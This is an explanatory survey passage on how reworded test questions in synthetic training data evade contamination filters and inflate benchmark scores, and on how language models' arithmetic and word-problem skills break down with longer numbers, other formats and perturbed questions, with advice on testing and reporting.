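### How synthetic data gets past contamination filters

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants of them, in the training data. Developers usually look for it by searching for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. Suppose a test includes the question, "A library lends 45 books on Monday and a third as many on Tuesday. How many does it lend in total?" The training data might contain a rewritten version, "Readers borrowed 45 novels on day one. The next day's figure was one third of that. Find the sum." A filter that searches for ten matching words in a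 row would miss the rewrite, though the problem and its answer, 60, are the same.

A model that rewrites web pages can produce such variants without anyone intending it, because some pages contain test questions and discussions of them. A model can also write a variant from scratch. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) had a model write new questions about passages from DROP, a reading test, and found that 9 out of 50 were paraphrases of existing DROP questions. It found no paraphrases for CondaQA, another reading test. The model may have written the nine without remembering the test, since two people given the same passage might also ask the same question. Either way, a model trained on those nine would have practised the test's questions.

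Word-matching filters are still common. Niklaus and colleagues checked their rewritten web pages for ten-word matches with their benchmarks and flagged at most 0.057% of documents for any combination of prompt and rewriter. *CHIMERA* (2026), which describes a synthetic reasoning dataset, found no matches of eight words or more with GPQA Diamond and concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain the gains. Both checks are good evidence against copying, but neither could have detected a thorough paraphrase.

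In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters miss. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open model, and all the data from its later training stages. For each test question, a program found the training examples closest in meaning. A language model then judged whether each example was a duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the question. Every problem in MBPP had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

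The 100% figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will include several such functions. The definition of a duplicate also includes more general problems whose solutions cover the test question.

### How much reworded questions raise scores

*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation*, a 2025 paper on models that process both images and text, found that training on paraphrased test questions raised scores on the original questions, even though the researchers had chosen the paraphrases that shared the fewest phrases with the originals. This shows that paraphrases leak answers, but it doesn't show whether the models learned anything more general.

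To separate the two, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related test. In the table, "similar examples" are training examples that are close in meaning to the test questions but aren't duplicates of them.

| Training text | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR (short stories)** | | | **TrueDetective** |
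| None | – | 66% | 28% |
| Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| Reworded versions | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| Similar examples | – | 65–69% | 25–27% |
| **MBPP (programming)** | | | **HumanEval** |
| None | – | 46% | 55% |
| Exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| Reworded versions | 55% | 54% | 67% |
| Similar examples | – | 49% | 53% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on questions that had no duplicate in the training data, so the models can't just have memorised the answers. But accuracy on TrueDetective, a set of detective stories, didn't improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the model gets better at one test's style of question but not at the wider skill. Their evidence that the wider skill didn't improve is weak. Guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, so the test may be too hard for this model to show a moderate improvement. Part of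 the improvement on MuSR may also come from distillation, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the duplicates, and a stronger teacher gave larger gains.

On a third test, a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, reworded versions barely helped, and one kind made the model worse. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of about half the test. The developers have since corrected this.

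A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded MuSR questions, four versions of each question in one half of the test. After ten passes, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on that half and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean model getting worse during training. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples was estimated from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data.

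Effects in released models may be smaller. *SHELF* (2026) reports accuracy drops of up to eight points on GSM1k, a set of new school word problems made to match GSM8K.

### When practice is a legitimate way to learn

Training on questions similar to those in a test can still build real ability, as practice questions do for students. The programming results support this. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on a different test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, while training on exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems. The HumanEval gain is only about twice its standard error, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits the earlier evidence that models learn facts better from varied text than from repeated text. Spiesberger and colleagues describe the benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory, and accept that a model trained on every common task could be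 useful even if its generalisation were largely shallow.

The line between contamination and teaching is also unclear. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) describes four levels of contamination in synthetic data: exact copies, paraphrases, problems of a similar type, and problems that call for similar reasoning. Most teachers would consider problems of the last two kinds a normal part of teaching.

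Whether contamination matters depends on what the test score is supposed to measure. For example, a generated training sum differs from a test sum only in its numbers, so by a broad definition every addition test is contaminated for a model trained on generated sums. The score can still measure whether the model can add, as long as the test uses new numbers, but it is weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

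The reply is weaker for factual recall. Training on a reworded question about when a treaty was signed teaches the model that date but not the date of any other treaty. At most, practice on questions helps the model recall other facts it has already stored, as it did with the invented biographies. If the training data contain the answers to a 3,000-question test, the score no longer indicates how well the model knows the millions of facts the test was meant to sample.

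Testers can reduce the problem by writing new questions after a model's training has ended, though these may still closely resemble the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting, alongside each main test, a related test on which the model already scores well above chance. If a developer's synthetic data happen to cover one of the five benchmarks that forecasters use to predict a model's other scores, the inflated result will raise all of those predictions.

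## Why a skill shown in one setting can fail in another

A model that does well on a task in tests can still fail at it when the numbers are longer, the question arrives as a photo, or the model has no calculator. Addition is useful for studying this because the rules are the same for long and short numbers and a program can check every answer. Small models trained on generated sums usually fail just beyond the lengths they trained on. Large commercial models get worse more gradually as the numbers get longer, and some of their mistakes depend on details that wouldn't matter to a person.

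### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random pairs of equal-length numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. They gave all 10,000 addition problems to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and asked for only the answer. They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any response that contained the correct number, even if it also contained a wrong one.

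Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, though they sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the wrong answers:

| Developer | Model | Share of errors from misalignment or a close carry |
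|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 63% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |

Misalignment means adding digits from the wrong columns. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the model shifts the first number one place to the left, it adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 instead and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time. Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments.

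The main problem for Claude Opus 4.1 was close carries, where the tens digits add up to 9 or 10. In 352 + 241, the tens add up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 593. A model that carries anyway writes 693. In 352 + 251, the tens add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 503 instead of 603. Models write the hundreds digit first, so they have to determine whether the tens will carry before writing them, which is hardest when the total is this close to the cutoff.

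About one column in five is a close carry. For some models, especially Gemma 3, errors on these columns appeared to be independent, so accuracy falls with length as exact match does when digit errors are independent. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong 2% of the time and makes no other mistakes. A 20-digit sum has about four close carries, so the model gets 92% of such sums right. A 100-digit sum has about 20, and accuracy falls to 67%. A forecaster could estimate the 2% error rate from short sums and use it to predict accuracy on longer ones, but misalignment errors don't follow such a simple rule.

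### Why GPT-5 did better at multiples of three

GPT-5's accuracy was higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three, most clearly for long numbers. The likely cause is its tokenizer, which cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter last group:

| Number | Tokens | What the token 456 stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,234,567 | 123, 456, 7 | 4,560 |
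| 12,345,678 | 123, 456, 78 | 45,600 |
| 123,456,789 | 123, 456, 789 | 456,000 |

Only the last row's tokens match the groups that people mark with commas. In the other two rows, the last group is short, and the model has to account for its length to compute the place value of every earlier token. This probably makes it easier to misalign digits, although Bie and colleagues didn't look inside the model to check.

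Results from other models fit this explanation. Misalignment errors also rose and fell in a cycle of three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in the same way, but not in Gemini or Gemma, which read one digit at a time. When GPT-4o and Opus misaligned numbers, they typically shifted them by three places, while Gemini and Gemma typically shifted them by one. Bie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 became more accurate when separators forced it to group digits from the right. However, the models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

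GPT-5 is more likely to get a 61-digit sum wrong than a 63-digit one, which a person wouldn't expect. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would overestimate its accuracy at most other lengths.

### Calculators, written steps and newer models

With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. Python adds whole numbers exactly at any of these lengths, so the remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. A test of a model with tools therefore measures whether it uses them and reports their output correctly, which is a different skill from addition.

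Language models can add exactly without a tool. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent added new components to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters by writing the components' weights directly instead of training them. In all ten sessions, the modified models got every sum of up to 30 digits right, although the agent could run them only on sums of up to 12 digits. Even a small transformer can therefore hold a reliable method for addition, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce one.

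Letting a model work through the problem also helps, but it has a drawback. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested later models on 44 combinations of number format and basic task, including arithmetic, comparison and rounding tasks. The test covers both familiar lengths and longer ones, although outsiders can't know exactly which lengths these models trained on.

| Model | Familiar lengths | Longer numbers |
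|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

The problem with length persisted in models newer than those Bie and colleagues tested, but the high thinking setting nearly closed the gap for Gemini 3. With that setting, the model used about 21 times as many tokens per question and did slightly worse at familiar lengths.

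A model that writes out its reasoning can fail by never finishing its answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested versions of Olmo 3 7B on sums of two, four and six digits. Writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy by 6.2 points on problems it finished both with and without them. But on six-digit sums it often failed to finish, sometimes even with a very large token limit. A score that covers only finished answers would leave out these failures.

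### Multiplication in text, images and audio

In April 2026, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, changed the form of the question while keeping the numbers the same. They presented 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, for models that accept it, as audio. They also compared numerals with number words, such as "forty-seven times thirty-six". To measure difficulty, they defined

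$$\text{load} = \text{total digits} \times \text{non-zero digits}$$

with both counts taken over the two numbers together. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64, and two five-digit ones have a load of 100. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's accuracy in each format. For numbers without zeros, their published constants give these predictions:

| Model and format | Three digits × four digits | Four × four | Five × five |
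|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, typed numerals | 96% | 68% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, image of number words | 78% | 41% | 1% |
| Grok 4.20, typed numerals | 92% | 67% | 3% |
| Grok 4.20, image of number words | 54% | 24% | 1% |

GPT-5.4 goes from near-perfect to almost useless at multiplication when each number gains one or two digits. The format of the numbers matters most for problems between these easy and hard sizes. When multiplying three-digit by four-digit numbers, Grok 4.20's accuracy drops from 92% to 54% if the numbers are written as words in an image. Misreading apparently isn't the cause, since models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in separate checks.

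Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same accuracy in text, images and audio, so a developer can't assume that images reduce every model's accuracy by the same amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any format up to a load of 100 and began making them only at around 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models.

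The errors in multiplication also differ from those in addition. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a model adding numbers in effect estimates how much will carry from the columns to the right, then rounds the estimate to a whole number. When the estimate is near a rounding boundary, slight noise can make it round the wrong way and leave a digit off by one. This explanation fits the close-carry errors well.

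In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested whether the same account covers multiplication. They gave five open models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters 16,991 problems, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit times four-digit numbers. The account failed, and for Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit numbers, its best fit predicted the error rate worse than a flat line did.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it was usually off by an even amount. This was true of 92.7% of 3,542 wrong tens digits, compared with 44.4% expected from guessing. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model was far more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. Off-by-one errors dominated only in the highest columns. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, though those two got so few problems right that their errors may have been closer to guesses.

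The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model also got more problems right than the 2-billion-parameter one (60.8% against 56.4%). So neither a model's size nor its pattern of addition errors would have reliably predicted its performance on multiplication.

### New names and numbers in word problems

A tester can change the names and numbers in a word problem but keep the steps of the solution the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in GSM-Symbolic, a test with 50 new versions of each of 100 questions from GSM8K. They found lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

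Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of these models, all open and under 30 billion parameters. After accounting for the difficulty shared by all versions of a question, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and correcting for this removed the effect in four of those eight models. When models wrote a Python function instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference.

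This is a strong objection to the claim that all these models merely matched patterns. The other 12 models may still have been affected, because a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected with only 100 original questions.

Random changes may also miss versions of a problem that a model fails on, because a model can be fairly robust to typical changes and still fail badly on particular ones. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for these versions. It first collects a model's correct solutions to many versions of a problem. It then changes one name or number at a time and keeps the changes that push the model's response furthest from those solutions. In tests on seven Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models with up to 72 billion parameters, scores dropped up to five times as much on the versions it found as on random ones.

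Results for newer models are mixed. In Ni's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main GSM-Symbolic questions and 94.3% on versions with an extra clause, so it shows little of the old weakness there. With the extra clause, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 75.7% to 85.5%, and Gemini 3 with minimal thinking fell from 26.4% to 10.5%. Some of these figures may reflect how the test prompted the models or extracted their answers, because an extra clause should make a problem harder, and 26.4% is implausibly low for a model that did so well on basic arithmetic.

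Irrelevant details can still mislead models on harder material. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant detail to questions from a graduate economics exam lowered accuracy by about 13 points on average. Accuracy fell most on the questions the models had rated as easy, so their difficulty ratings wouldn't have revealed the risk.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

The best-known study of this mismatch, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list. Each task had 15 natural wordings, and each question had a difficulty rating based partly on surveys of people.

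Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. Models usually did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide to their performance. But the gains came mostly on harder questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy tasks. In one example from the paper, a model can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =".

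The models also became less likely to avoid questions. The earliest ones often produced text that didn't answer the question, while GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, a measure much like the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, rose with training compute. Some of the early avoidance was rambling rather than caution, but readers are less likely to mistake rambling for an answer.

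It is unclear how far this still holds. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. Not all models still tend to answer everything, as the low hallucination rates of Google's Gemini 4 models show.

The tasks that are hard for people still differ from those that are hard for models. In the word puzzles in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people found "illicit" 84% of the time, while the models found it 2% of the time. Double letters seemed to be a particular problem for the models. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch in Dutch word puzzles, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong. Models generally did better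 on puzzles that more people solved, so human difficulty remains a rough guide to model difficulty. Neither study repeats the 2024 comparison, and word puzzles may exaggerate the mismatch because models read tokens instead of letters.

### What to vary and how to report it

For arithmetic, these results suggest that testers should vary the length of the numbers one digit at a time, the number of close carries, and whether the question is given as numerals, words or an image. They should also run the model with and without tools, and at more than one level of reasoning. For word problems, they can change the names and numbers, reword the question and add an irrelevant detail, preferably one change at a time so that they can separate the effects. GSM-Symbolic, for example, was meant to change only the surface of each problem, but it also made the numbers larger.

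A model can also fail a test it has already passed. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several that were flawless on one run failed completely on another.

An average over all these settings can hide a serious weakness, so a report should also name the worst setting and give its score. Another measure counts a question as passed only if the model gets every version right. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used ten versions of each instruction. On instructions about how many words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% on the ordinary score to 88% on this stricter one, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. If Qwen3-32B's failures had been independent across versions, only about 16% of instructions would have passed. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain instructions, which a developer could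 look for.

The lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% at every length, and a tester tries 100 sums at each of 100 lengths. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, so the lowest will typically be around 82% even though no length is harder than the others. The tester should identify the worst settings with one set of questions and measure them again with a new set.

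Errors that users don't expect can become more common even as a model's average score rises. In a hypothetical test with 200 easy and 800 hard questions, an older model gets 190 easy and 240 hard ones right, for a score of 43%. Its successor gets 186 easy and 640 hard ones right, for a score of 83%, but its mistakes on easy questions rise from 10 to 14. Users of the older model soon learn to check everything, while users of the newer one may reasonably check only the hard answers and miss those 14 mistakes.

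Checking doesn't catch every error either. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge models' answers, the participants reliably spotted wrong ones only for easy additions and some anagrams. If reports gave accuracy separately for the questions people find easy, users would at least know whether they can safely skip checking those answers.
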